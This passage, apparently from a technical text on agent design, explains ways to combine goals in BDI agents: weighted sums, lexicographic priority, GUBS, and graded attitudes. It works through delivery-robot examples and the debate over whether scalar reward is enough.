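Utility functions also lack the commitment that Wellman and Doyle set aside. A utility function can rank a new route above the current one at minute 20 and below it at minute 21, and it includes no rule for when the robot should stop reconsidering. A designer who adds utilities to a BDI system therefore still needs a rule for when the agent may drop its intentions.

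## Weighting goals and trading them off

The operator wants ten parcels delivered and a short mean delivery time. Plan B delivers ten with a mean of 30 minutes, plan C delivers nine with a mean of 20, and no plan is best on both counts. A designer can combine the two aims in four ways:

- A *hard constraint* removes every plan that fails it, and the other goals rank the plans that remain. If the robot must deliver ten parcels, C is out and B beats A on time. If every plan fails, the constraint gives no guidance.
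- *Lexicographic priority* ranks plans on the most important goal and uses lower goals only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. With parcels first, A and B tie, and time puts B ahead. With time first, C wins.
- A *weighted sum* multiplies each quantity by a number and adds the results, so a large enough gain on one goal makes up for a loss on another.
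- The designer can also leave some plans *unranked*, as the ceteris paribus statements did with B and C.

### Weights as exchange rates

Suppose each plan earns w points per parcel and loses one point per minute of mean delivery time:

score = w × parcels − minutes

Plan B scores 10w − 30 and plan C scores 9w − 20, so B scores higher if w is above 10 and C scores higher if it is below. Plan A always scores 10 less than B. The weight w is an exchange rate, in minutes per parcel. Choosing C over B saves ten minutes but gives up one parcel, which is a good trade only if a parcel is worth less than ten minutes.

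Because the weight has units, changing the units of one quantity changes the exchange rate. Here is the choice at w = 5, first with time in minutes and then with time in hours:

| Unit of time | Plan B | Plan C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 50 − 30 = 20 | 45 − 20 = 25 | C |
| Hours | 50 − 0.5 = 49.5 | 45 − 0.33 = 44.67 | B |

In the second row, a parcel is worth five hours, or 300 minutes. The designer would have to deduct 60 points per hour to keep the original rate.

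Some designers try to avoid the problem by rescaling each quantity so that the worst available plan gets 0 and the best gets 1, then weighting them equally. With only B and C on the list, B gets 1 for parcels and 0 for time, C gets the reverse, and they tie. Adding plan A stretches the range of times to 40 minutes, which raises B's time score to 0.5. B now beats C by 1.5 to 1, even though A is worse than B and so would never be chosen. Rescaling therefore also sets an exchange rate, one that depends on which plans are on the list.

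### When a weighted sum is justified

The standard textbook on such trade-offs is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). For choices without risk, the main condition is *mutual preferential independence*. Take any group of features and compare outcomes that differ only in that group. The operator's ranking of them must not depend on the levels of the other features. With three or more features, and some technical assumptions, this guarantees a score with a separate term for each:

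v = v₁(parcels) + v₂(minutes) + v₃(contents)

With only two features, the condition is too weak, and the designer also needs a condition on how trade-offs at different levels fit together.

The third feature, what the parcels contain, gives a simple example of a violation. The operator prefers B to C when the parcels contain books, but C to B when they contain frozen food, because ten minutes then matter more than one parcel. No sum of separate terms can fit both preferences. The contents are the same in B and C on any given day, so v₃ cancels out of the comparison, and the remaining terms must give the same ranking whatever the parcels contain.

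The robot's score also makes the stronger assumption that every parcel is worth the same number of minutes. An operator might accept an extra hour for the first parcel but only five minutes for the tenth. A constant w cannot represent this, but a sum of separate terms can if v₁ rises steeply at first and then levels off.

Risk adds the condition of additive independence, which the desk in two parcels violated.

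### Options that no weights select

Suppose the robot serves two customers and can deliver ten parcels to the first, ten to the second, or four to each. The options are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). With nonnegative weights a and b, at least one of them positive, the options score 10a, 10b and 4a + 4b.

The larger of 10a and 10b is at least their average, 5a + 5b, which is always more than 4a + 4b. One of the lopsided options therefore scores higher than the balanced one whatever the weights. Yet each alternative to (4, 4) is worse for one customer, so (4, 4) is on the *Pareto front*, the set of options that can't be improved for one customer without making another worse off. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no linear weighting favours options in the front's concave regions, where it dips inward.

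The failure comes from the linear weights, and a single curved score can still favour balanced options. If the designer adds the square roots of the two deliveries, the lopsided options score about 3.16 and the balanced one scores 4.

Whether the choice is repeated also matters. A robot that alternates between the lopsided options delivers an average of five parcels a day to each customer, which is more than four. An operator therefore has a reason to want (4, 4) if they want both customers served every day, but not if they care only about monthly totals.

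### Prioritised goals in a BDI logic

BDI logics have no weights, but they can rank whole goals. In *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, Khan and Lespérance (2010) give each goal its own level, with level 0 the most important. Goals may conflict, and some may be impossible. The agent works through them in order of priority to select its *chosen* goals, which serve as intentions.

The agent starts with all the futures that are possible as far as it knows. Write Rₙ for the possible futures in which the goal at level n holds, and Sₙ for the futures that survive after level n:

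Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ ∩ Rₙ if this contains at least one future, and Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ otherwise

In the second case, the goal is impossible or conflicts with goals above it, so the agent marks it inactive but keeps it on the list.

In their example, an agent wants always to be rich, to get a PhD at some point, and always to be happy, in that order. It knows that a PhD rules out both riches and happiness, but that it could be rich and happy together. It therefore chooses riches, sets the PhD aside, and chooses happiness. Then it goes bankrupt. Riches are now impossible, so the agent works down the list again, and this time the PhD survives. Happiness conflicts with the PhD and becomes inactive. (As printed, the definition requires a chosen goal to hold in the surviving futures at *every* level. Happiness does not hold throughout the futures that survive level 0, so it could never have been a chosen goal. The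 example works if the definition says *some* level.)

The PhD goal can return because the agent keeps it on a list, whereas Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal includes no list from which a displaced goal could come back. But the list also weakens commitment. The agent stopped choosing happiness although it was neither happy for good nor sure that happiness was impossible, which the definition of a persistent goal rules out. Khan and Lespérance accept this weaker commitment. They describe their agent as an idealised one that reconsiders at every step, and they suggest that later versions could limit reconsideration to specific conditions.

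They also say that the agent maximises its utility, but the only utility in the logic is the order of the list. A goal at one level outweighs any number of goals below it. Each goal is still a condition that either holds or fails. If "deliver ten parcels" is on the list and the lift doors crush parcel 7, that goal becomes inactive, and the robot has no reason to deliver the other nine unless the designer also listed "deliver nine parcels".

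### What strict priority costs

The logic has no probabilities, but the same kind of ranking is common in probabilistic planning. A *dual criterion* ranks plans by their probability of reaching the goal and uses expected cost only to break ties.

Suppose one plan succeeds with probability 0.951 at a cost of 1,000, and another succeeds with probability 0.950 at a cost of 10. The dual criterion selects the first. In a thousand runs, that plan is expected to produce one more success than the second and to cost 990,000 more. Freire and Delgado (2017) prove in *GUBS* that for any gap in probability, however small, and any gap in cost, however large, there is a problem in which the dual criterion selects the costlier plan for its higher probability of success.

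They illustrate it with a traveller who wants to cross a river above a waterfall. A bridge 10,000 metres upstream is perfectly safe. The traveller could also walk part of the way and swim, and a longer walk lowers the chance of drifting over the waterfall. Under the dual criterion the traveller always walks to the bridge, even if swimming from 9,000 metres upstream would be almost as safe.

A hard constraint on the probability avoids this. *Epsilon-Safe Planning* (2013) describes a planner that looks for a plan with a success probability of at least 1 − ε, where the user sets ε. The paper recommends this approach when a utility model is infeasible or unwanted. With ε = 0.05, both plans in the example meet the limit of 0.95, and a designer can take the cheaper one. But at a limit of 0.9505, only the expensive plan passes, so a tiny change in the limit can raise the cost by 990.

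Another remedy is to allow slack, treating probabilities as tied if they are close enough. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) mention an algorithm of this kind in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. But if a designer applies slack to pairs of plans, the preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three plans have success probabilities of 0.9500, 0.9508 and 0.9516, at costs of 10, 100 and 1,000, and differences of up to 0.001 count as ties. The first plan beats the second on cost, and the second beats the third in the same way, but the third beats the first on probability because they differ by 0.0016.

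### GUBS

Freire and Delgado propose a criterion called GUBS, for "Goals with Utility-Based Semantic", that allows trades between probability and cost. A run with total cost C has utility:

U = u(C) + K if the run reaches the goal, and U = u(C) if it does not

Here u is a utility function for cost, and K is a fixed bonus for success. The agent maximises the expected value of U. Freire and Delgado set three conditions: u has a lowest value and a highest value, it falls as cost rises, and K is larger than the difference between those two values. Under these conditions, every run that reaches the goal is better than every run that does not, whatever their costs, because lower cost always adds less than K to U. Among runs that reach the goal, those with lower costs are better.

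This gives "goal" a definite meaning for single runs while leaving room for trades between plans, because a plan offers only a *chance* of the bonus. If u(C) = e^(−0.1C), the function that Freire and Delgado use in their experiments, then a cost of 10 has utility 0.368 and a cost of 1,000 has utility very close to 0. Suppose that each plan in the example costs the same whether or not it succeeds, and let K = 2:

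- expensive plan: 0.951 × 2 + 0 = 1.902
- cheap plan: 0.950 × 2 + 0.368 = 2.268

The cheap plan wins. The expensive plan's advantage is worth 0.001 × K, so it wins only if K is above about 368.

Freire and Delgado also prove a limit on how much probability the agent will give up. If one plan has success probability P and another has a lower probability P′, the agent can prefer the second only if

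P′ / P > K / (u_max − u_min + K)

With u ranging from 0 to 1, a K of 950 or more guarantees that the 0.951 plan is preferred whatever the costs. The designer can raise K to come as close to strict priority as needed, but no finite K gives strict priority in every problem.

The weighted score for parcels behaves the same way. If the mean time can never exceed 240 minutes, any w above 240 makes one more parcel outweigh any saving of time. But with w just above 240, a 0.001 chance of one more parcel is worth only about a quarter of a minute, so the robot will give up that chance to save more time than that.

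The designer still has to choose K and u, and the choice of u has side effects. With the exponential function, each further unit of cost matters less than the one before, so a robot that has already incurred a high cost becomes more willing to incur more to improve its chances. Its best action therefore depends on past costs as well as its current position. When the current was strongest in the river experiments, GUBS gave a lower chance of success than two older criteria for the same expected cost. Flattening the curve of u improved the results. Freire and Delgado attribute the worse trade-off to risk aversion in u, but the function favours gambles on cost, since an even chance of costs of 0 and 20 has an expected utility of 0.57, while a certain cost of 10 has only 0.37.

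GUBS also covers only one goal, and its rule that any success beats any failure is the reading that Wellman and Doyle rejected.

### The case for a single scale

The simplest argument for a common exchange rate is that inconsistent rates waste resources. Suppose one robot spends 20 minutes delivering an extra parcel while another skips a parcel that would have taken 5 minutes. If the first had skipped its parcel and the second had delivered its own, the firm would have delivered the same number of parcels in 15 fewer minutes. The firm can rule out this kind of waste only if every robot values a parcel at the same number of minutes.

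A more general argument uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that preferences meeting four conditions can be represented by a single utility function. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) apply these conditions to an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Reducing these goals to one number seems hard, but a designer who refuses to do so must give up at least one of the four conditions, and which one depends on the method used instead.

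Constraints on averages give up independence. Suppose the robot should deliver as many parcels as possible, provided that its lowest battery level averages at least 20%:

| Plan | Parcels | Lowest battery level |
|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 20% |
| Y | 12 | 10% |
| Z | 5 | 40% |

X is better than Y, which breaks the constraint. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot carries out plan Z or the original plan, X or Y. Mixing X with Z gives an average of 6.5 parcels at 30%. Mixing Y with Z gives 8.5 parcels at 25%, which also meets the constraint, so the mixture with Y is better. This reversal violates independence, because both plans were mixed with the same third plan in the same proportion. Bowling and colleagues use an example of the same form.

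Lexicographic priority keeps independence but gives up continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues restate Melvin Hausner's 1950s theorem that preferences satisfying the other three conditions always have a utility, though it may be a list of numbers. The agent compares these lists in order, moving to the second number only if the first ones are equal. They then add an axiom, "Safety First", for an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than any safe alternative. This violates continuity, which would require some gamble between a good morning and a fatal accident to be exactly as good as a mediocre morning.

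It is doubtful that anyone has such preferences. If hitting a pedestrian is such an outcome, a robot that can remove all risk by staying in the depot must stay there, even if the risk on a delivery round is only one in a billion. If every plan carries some risk, the robot must accept any delay that reduces it further.

### Incomplete preferences and money pumps

Leaving options unranked gives up completeness, the first of the four conditions. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan object to this condition in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They ask what currency could measure both a walk on the beach and eating breakfast, and they cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on values, such as happiness and justice, that some people think cannot be compared. They also note that the economist Robert Aumann criticised completeness in 1962 because it requires so much of the person who holds the preferences.

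Having no ranking differs from being indifferent. Suppose the operator is sure only that a parcel is worth between 5 and 15 minutes, and ranks one plan above another only if every weight in that range agrees. B beats A by 10 points at every weight, so it ranks higher. B's lead over C is w − 10, which ranges from −5 to 5, so the two are unranked. Let plan C⁺ be C with one minute less. An operator who was indifferent between B and C would prefer C⁺ to B. This operator still can't rank the two, because B's lead over C⁺ ranges from −6 to 4.

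Critics reply with a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look acceptable to an agent but together leave it worse off. The classic example is an agent whose preferences run in a circle, as they do for the three plans compared using slack. If the agent holds the third plan, it will pay a little to swap it for the second, pay again to swap that for the first, and pay once more to get the third plan back.

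A similar series of trades can leave an agent with incomplete preferences worse off. The robot starts with C⁺. Someone offers B in exchange, and since neither is better, the robot may accept. Then someone offers C for B, and again it may accept. If it accepts both trades, it ends up with C, which is a minute slower than C⁺.

Defenders of incomplete preferences reply that nothing forced the robot to accept either trade, whereas the agent with circular preferences wanted each of its trades. They add that if the robot knows both offers are coming, it can compare the final results and rule out C, because C⁺ is available and better. If the offers come as a surprise, it can follow a rule of never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up, so after exchanging C⁺ for B, it would refuse C.

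This rule stops the loss, but it makes the choice between B and C depend on the past. Some critics hold that a rational choice should depend only on what is still available, but this is a further assumption that the loss of a minute does not establish. Critics can also point out that a robot that takes B over C⁺ and then keeps B over C behaves as if a parcel were worth, say, 12 minutes. On another morning it might keep C⁺, as if a parcel were worth 8. The rule does not make the robot's preferences complete, but its behaviour in each short series of choices fits some single weight. The money pump shows that an agent with incomplete preferences needs a policy for sequences of choices, but not that it needs a complete ranking.

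Khan and Lespérance object to tied priorities for a more practical reason. An earlier logic by Steven Shapiro and Gerhard Brewka let several goals share a priority level but didn't specify which to choose when two of them conflicted, so the agent's chosen goals could change after an action that had no bearing on either. Khan and Lespérance therefore put all goals in a strict order. A designer could instead keep the ties and add a rule that the agent sticks with its earlier choice, or have it ask the operator.

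### The dispute over scalar reward

The same disagreement arose in reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to collect reward. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception to find nuts, memory to recall where it hid them, and social skills to keep others from stealing them. The reward is a *scalar*, or single number, which they say can represent weighted combinations of objectives. They treat learning with several objectives as a special case that a general solution would cover.

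Vamplew and colleagues reply that a scalar reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They argue that linear weights miss some of the best compromises, such as (4, 4), and that no scalar can represent a lexicographic order. They add that animals pursue many things at once, and that how much water an animal would give up for food changes with its hunger and thirst.

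The argument about linear weights does not rule out a nonlinear utility. Changing needs do not rule out a scalar reward, because the reward can depend on how hungry the animal is. The argument about lexicographic order is sound when the first quantity varies continuously. Suppose a score ranked plans strictly by success probability and then by cost. For each probability, the scores from the highest-cost plan to the lowest-cost plan would span an interval on the number line, and the intervals for different probabilities could not overlap. Every interval contains a fraction, so each probability would have its own fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such score exists. With a finite list of outcomes, such a score does exist, as the weight of more than 240 minutes per parcel shows.

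The two papers also partly answer different questions. Silver and colleagues make a claim about abilities, which they distinguish in a footnote from the *reward hypothesis* that rewards can represent all goals. An agent could develop every ability of a good courier while maximising a reward that misstates what its operator wants. Vamplew and colleagues address this problem when they argue that designers should avoid scalar reward even if it could produce general intelligence.

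Their practical arguments are more convincing. A robot that has recorded nine parcels and 20 minutes for plan C can immediately calculate C's score under a new weight, which it could not do from the old score of 25 alone. It can also explain which trade-off it made and detect when a trade-off is unfamiliar. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system that keeps the objectives separate could recognise that this trade-off is new and refer the decision to a person or shut down safely. Such a system can still combine the objectives into one number when it chooses an action.

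Later work has mostly replaced the yes-or-no question with conditions. Bowling and colleagues show which conditions preferences must satisfy for a scalar reward to represent them. They accept that lists of rewards can express more, but only by violating at least one of these conditions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says that whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Abel and colleagues advise designers to learn what the conditions exclude before writing a reward. Shakerinava and colleagues report that lexicographic rewards keep many of the useful properties of scalar rewards, but that constraints on averages do not.

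### Where weights come from

A designer can ask the operator for a weight directly, but the question has to specify amounts. "Do parcels matter more than time?" has no useful answer, because it depends on how many parcels and how much time. The designer can get the exchange rate by asking, "How much slower could the round be before a tenth parcel was no longer worth it?"

People do not always report their preferences consistently. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, many participants chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but set a higher price on the second. A designer who ranked the bets by these participants' prices would have got the opposite order from one who ranked them by their choices.

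The alternative is to infer weights from choices. If the operator picks B over C, then w is above 10. If the operator also picks a plan with nine parcels and a mean of 15 minutes over B, then 9w − 15 is more than 10w − 30, so w is below 15. More choices narrow the range. If two choices contradict each other, the operator may have made a mistake, or the exchange rate may not be constant, and we can't tell which from the choices alone. Statistical methods allow for mistakes by assuming that the operator is more likely to pick the higher-scoring plan when the difference in score is larger, but they still need the right form of score. A single w fitted to choices about both books and frozen food would be wrong for at least one of them.

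Developers of language models use the same approach on a large scale, training a reward model on people's comparisons between answers. *LEMUR* (2026) warns that reducing comparisons to one reward can conflate different criteria, and learns a separate reward model for each objective instead. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that training on one combined reward favours whichever objectives are easiest to optimise, and gives helpfulness and harmlessness as an example. The balance that training produces may therefore differ from the weights in the formula.

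Some developers choose a weight by checking how it affects the ranking of answers. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes how to train agents that search for information before answering. The reward is the accuracy of the answer, from 0 to 1, plus 0.25 times a measure of search progress, also from 0 to 1. A fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one, but an answer with accuracy 0.4 after a perfect search scores 0.65 and outranks one with accuracy 0.6 and no measured progress. To see how common such reversals were, the developers applied several weights to 3,840 saved runs and compared 2,617 pairs with unequal accuracy.

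Vamplew and colleagues suggest postponing the choice of weight. In their "review and adjust" cycle, the system first works out which policies are best under different utility functions. It then selects and carries out one policy, and an overseer reviews the result and can change the selection without retraining the system. In the delivery robot example, the system would first find that B is best if a parcel is worth more than ten minutes and C is best if it is worth less. An operator who is sure only that a parcel is worth between 12 and 20 minutes can then choose B.

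## Adding numbers to BDI agents

In each cycle, a BDI program takes in new events, updates its beliefs, decides which goals to pursue, picks a plan for each goal from a library, and carries out a step. Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith observe in *A Soft COP Model for Goal Deliberation in a BDI Agent* that popular systems usually make these decisions without quantities, dropping a goal when it conflicts with another or no longer seems possible. Researchers have tried adding numbers at almost every point in the cycle. These additions range from small ones that affect only the choice of plan to large ones that change what it means to have a goal or an intention.

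### Preferences among plans

A library often contains several plans for the same goal. The delivery robot might reach the fourth floor by the lift or by the stairs. Jason, a widely used BDI language, takes the first applicable plan in the program unless the designer changes this rule.

*Preference-Based Reasoning in BDI Agent Systems* (2016), by Simeon Visser and colleagues, lets users influence which plan an agent chooses. Users state preferences about how the agent achieves a goal, including the resources it consumes. A plan usually has subgoals, each with several plans of its own, so an early choice depends on later ones. Suppose the robot can enter a building by the front door, after which it will use 3% of its battery if the lift works and 7% if it has to climb the stairs. Entering by the loading bay always uses 4%. An operator who wants to save battery cannot rank the two entrances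 without knowing what may follow. Before choosing, the agent therefore summarises the properties and resource needs of all the subgoals and plans below each option.

Here the number is assigned to a way of achieving a goal the agent already has. It can represent an open-ended objective such as "use as little battery as possible", because the agent can compare any two plans without a target level. But such a preference cannot make the robot give up a delivery, however much battery the delivery uses. This arrangement is roughly right for the operator's three instructions, with the ten deliveries as goals and mean delivery time as a preference among ways of making them.

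The mean delivery time also depends on the order of the robot's deliveries, which choosing a plan for one goal at a time does not determine. In *GROVE*, Leask compares complete executions that interleave the steps of several plans. The agent removes the executions it could not carry out, then selects the most preferred of the rest. Leask gives the example of a Mars rover that is driving to collect rock samples when it notices another interesting rock. It has to work out whether it can reach the rock, whether the collection vessel has room, and whether to leave one of the other rocks behind. Ranking complete executions, unlike ranking plans for one goal, can lead the rover to abandon an intention on which it has already made progress.

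Comparing whole executions takes a lot of computation. The steps of two ten-step plans can interleave in 184,756 ways, even before the agent considers alternative plans. Leask therefore also describes a bounded version that samples the possible executions, and gives conditions under which it still commits to a rational execution.

### Learned values for plans

A program can also learn from experience which plan to prefer. One method is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the total reward that follows each choice in each situation. After every attempt, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the result. If the delivery ends with the attempt, the update is:

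new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

Suppose the reward is minus the number of minutes taken, the robot's estimates are −4 for the lift and −6 for the stairs, and the learning rate is 0.25. The robot takes the lift and needs 10 minutes. Its estimate for the lift falls to −4 + 0.25 × (−10 + 4) = −5.5, which is still better than the stairs. After a second trip of 10 minutes, the estimate is about −6.6, and the robot switches to the stairs. (When further choices follow, the update also counts the estimated value of the best next one.)

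Agiollo and Omicini's survey of machine learning in BDI agents describes a system that uses Q-learning to select plans by estimated reward, and a similar one for unmanned aircraft. Earlier systems learned decision trees that predicted whether a plan would succeed. A predicted probability of success doesn't distinguish one success from another, whereas the reward in the example is higher for a three-minute delivery than for a four-minute one.

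Learning has mostly entered BDI agents through planning. Of the 98 papers that Agiollo and Omicini cover, 62 concern planning, and 51 of those use learning to generate plans rather than only to choose or repair them. Three papers use learning to filter intentions, and none use it to generate the options from which an agent chooses its intentions. For the representation of desires, the survey reports six papers in its text but lists fifteen in its table. These counts are only a rough guide to the field, because the search covered only the first five pages of results for each query.

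Half of the 98 papers use language models. In some of these systems, a model proposes several next steps and a distance metric is used to pick one, but the distance need not measure how good the outcome would be. Agiollo and Omicini suggest that future work rank intentions by expected reward, so in the research they reviewed, learned values seldom determine what an agent pursues.

### Values on whole goals

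Designers can instead assign each goal a numerical value. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, do this for a planner that advises people after an earthquake. The planner is not a full BDI system, but its goals are ordinary achievement goals. Running a hospital is worth 25, and organising a survivors' camp is worth 18. The planner also has two norms, which are rules it may break for a penalty. The penalty is 5 for starting to build a shelter within three time units of detecting shocks, and 10 for failing to stop the water distribution within two time units of detecting poison.

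The utility of a plan is the total value of the goals it achieves minus the total cost of the norms it violates:

U(π) = Σ v(g) − Σ c(n)

For a single activation of each norm, the formula gives these results:

| Goals achieved | Norms violated | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital and camp | None | 43 |
| Hospital and camp | Shelter | 38 |
| Hospital and camp | Shelter and water | 28 |
| Hospital | None | 25 |
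| Camp | None | 18 |

If waiting for the shocks to pass would make the camp impossible, the planner should break the shelter norm, because 38 is more than 25. Shams and colleagues intend this result, arguing that an agent may be better off breaking a norm that would prevent it from achieving an important goal.

The formula counts every violation of a norm but counts each goal only once. Each activation of a norm creates a new instance with its own deadline, so ignoring two detections of poison incurs a penalty of 20. A goal is achieved if its condition is true in at least one state of the plan. The hospital goal requires medics, water and medicines to all be present, and it is worth 25 whether the hospital stays open for one time unit or a month. The values also leave out time and resources, so two plans that achieve the same goals and violate the same norms tie even if one takes twice as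 long.

A plan must by definition achieve at least one goal, so doing nothing does not count as a plan, and the optimal plan can have a negative score. Suppose the only available plan sets up the camp but ignores two detections of poison. It scores 18 − 20 = −2 and is optimal because there is no other plan.

Assigning values to whole goals therefore lets an agent choose which goals to pursue, which preferences among plans for one goal cannot do. But to express "house as many survivors as possible" this way, the designer must list a separate goal for each number of survivors. Shams and colleagues implement the planner as a logic program, which they present as a proof of concept. Each solution of the program is one plan, and they prove that the solutions match their definitions.

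### Deliberation as a soft-constraint problem

Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith assign numbers to the agent's whole mental state. Their agent has beliefs, desires, candidate goals, adopted goals and intentions. Candidate goals may conflict, but adopted goals must be consistent with each other and with the agent's beliefs, achievable with its plans, and reasonable. For example, an office worker who asks for a new laptop on two successive days has probably forgotten the first request, so the second is unreasonable. In each cycle, the agent compares the states it could move to by adopting, suspending, modifying or dropping goals.

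Some constraints on these moves are soft, so the agent may break them at a cost. "Don't invite multiple candidates on the same day" could be one for an assistant that arranges job interviews. Each possible next state satisfies each soft constraint to a degree between 0 and 1, and the lowest degree is the state's score, v. The agent also has an objective function, f, which in the paper's example adds up the weights of the adopted goals. One way to combine the two is:

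F = v + f

In the example, a personal assistant program is buying its user a laptop and arranging a trip to a conference. The user then asks to attend a second conference, but there isn't enough money for it, and the user forbids the program to drop any existing intention. The program's best option is to cut the first trip down to the main conference and adopt a new goal of applying for a travel grant. If the grant is awarded, the program can adopt the goal of attending the second conference. The program estimates that the laptop purchase is 90% complete and the first trip 25% complete, but the example's objective function uses neither these figures nor the penalty for changing the trip.

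Like any weighted sum, the formula is sensitive to the scale of its terms. The score v never exceeds 1, while f grows with the number of goals. A state with v = 0.9 and two goals weighing 0.5 and 0.4 scores 1.8. Adding two more goals with weights of 0.6 and 0.3 raises f to 1.8, so the larger set scores 1.9 even if it almost completely violates a constraint and lowers v to 0.1. The paper also suggests ranking states by v first and using f only to break ties, which avoids this result but gives the constraints strict priority over the goals.

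Using the lowest degree also has a drawback. A state that satisfies three constraints to degrees 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 gets the same v as one that satisfies all three to degree 0.3.

The framework places few limits on f, so a designer could express an open-ended objective by including expected delivery time in it. In the example, however, f depends only on which goals the agent has adopted, and each of those is still a condition. The agent also looks only one cycle ahead. Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith report no experiments and say that researchers still need to find out whether an agent that must react quickly can solve such problems fast enough.

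### Partial satisfaction and progress

In all these systems, a goal is either achieved or not. M. Birna van Riemsdijk and Neil Yorke-Smith allow partial achievement in *Towards Reasoning with Partial Goal Satisfaction in Intelligent Agents* (2010). They give each goal a measure of progress with ordered values, and a value at which the goal counts as complete. For "deliver ten parcels", the measure could be the number delivered and the completion value 10. After seven deliveries, the robot has achieved more of the goal than after three.

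This explains why delivering nine parcels is better than delivering none, which GOAL(delivered = 10) does not. The agent can also compare goals by its progress on each, or settle for a lower completion value when the original one becomes unattainable. An open-ended objective fits less well, because it has no completion value. The designer could keep only the measure, but the agent would then need some other rule for when to stop.

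An agent can measure its progress on a goal without measuring what the operator values. *Quantifying the Completeness of Goals in BDI Agent Systems*, which John Thangarajah and three colleagues published in 2014, estimates completeness from the resources a goal consumes and the effects it brings about, and illustrates the method with a case study of an autonomous robot. The two estimates can differ widely. Suppose the robot has used 6% of its battery on parcel 7 and expects to need another 2%. Measured by battery use, the goal is 6/8 = 75% complete. If the robot then finds the lift broken and needs 6% more for the stairs instead of 2%, completeness falls to 6/12 = 50%. Measured by its main effect, the goal is 0% complete throughout, because the parcel is still on board.

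The resource measure is informative about how much work remains, but a designer should not have the robot maximise it. If the robot wasted 6% of its battery driving in circles before making the same progress, it would have used 12% with 2% still to go. The goal would then count as 86% complete, although the delivery would be no more valuable and the robot would need just as much battery to finish.

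### Graded beliefs, desires and intentions

Ana Casali, Lluís Godo and Carles Sierra go further and attach degrees to all three attitudes. They introduced their model in *Graded BDI Models for Agent Architectures* (2005) and developed it in later papers. Each attitude has its own logic, and *bridge rules* carry conclusions from one logic to another.

The sentence "the agent believes that parcel 7 will arrive" has a degree, which can be the probability of arrival, while "parcel 7 will arrive" itself remains either true or false. A desire has a degree for how satisfied the agent would be if it were fulfilled, and a separate degree represents how strongly the agent rejects an outcome.

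One bridge rule produces the degree of an intention to achieve φ by plan α. It needs three numbers between 0 and 1: the desire for φ (d), the belief that α will achieve φ (r), and the cost of α (c). For an agent that gives equal weight to satisfaction and low cost, Casali and colleagues suggest:

intention = r × (d + (1 − c)) / 2

Suppose the robot can attempt one of two deliveries:

| Delivery | Desire | Belief | Cost | Intention |
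|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel 7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 × (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.36 |
| Parcel 8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.585 |

The agent acts on the intention with the highest degree, so the robot delivers parcel 8, although the operator more strongly wants parcel 7 delivered. A designer can choose a different function for an agent that should, for example, give less weight to cost.

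The formula resembles expected utility but differs in two ways. It multiplies the saving in cost by the probability of success, even though a robot usually uses battery power whether or not it succeeds. It also gives a degree of 0.5 to a plan that has zero cost and is certain to achieve something nobody wants, a higher degree than parcel 7 gets. A designer would need a separate rule to exclude such goals.

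Graded desires can represent an open-ended objective. The designer could give "mean ≤ m minutes" a degree of 60/(60 + m), which is 0.6 for 40 minutes and about 0.67 for 30. The degree keeps rising as the mean falls, so no achievable level has to be the final target. However, the bridge rule scores a plan separately for each level. Suppose plan A always takes 40 minutes, plan B takes 40 minutes half the time and 30 the other half, and both have zero cost. For "mean ≤ 40", both plans get 1 × (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8. For "mean ≤ 30", plan B gets only about 0.5 × (0.67 + 1)/2 = 0.42. Each plan's highest degree is therefore 0.8, and the robot has no reason to prefer plan B, even though it is never slower and is faster half the time. Expected utility would favour plan B because it averages over the possible results.

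### Deriving the attitudes from a decision tree

The systems so far begin with BDI attitudes and add numbers. Rao and Georgeff also showed how to go the other way. In *BDI Agents: From Theory to Practice* (1995), they start with a decision tree, complete with probabilities and payoffs, and derive the three accessibility relations from it:

1. Each way that the chance nodes might turn out becomes a possible world, which contains only the agent's own choices.
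2. The probabilities of the worlds go with the belief relation.
3. The payoffs at the ends of the branches go with the desire relation, which plays the part of GOAL.
4. A *deliberation function*, such as maximising expected utility, selects the best course of action. The worlds that the intention relation reaches contain only the selected branches.

Take the earlier example in which plan B leads to a stall if traffic is heavy:

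| World | Probability | Payoff of plan A | Payoff of plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Heavy traffic | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |

The robot does not know which world it is in, so it must choose the same plan for both. As before, plan B has the higher expected utility. The deliberation function therefore removes the A-branches, leaving two intention worlds in which the robot carries out plan B. Under maximin, the function would keep only the A-branches.

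At this stage the model can represent any objective a designer can write as payoffs, including an open-ended one. Rao and Georgeff then point out that designers often lack the probabilities and payoffs. They reduce each to two values, so the agent either believes something or does not, and either desires it or does not. The result is the logic of BEL, GOAL and INTEND described earlier.

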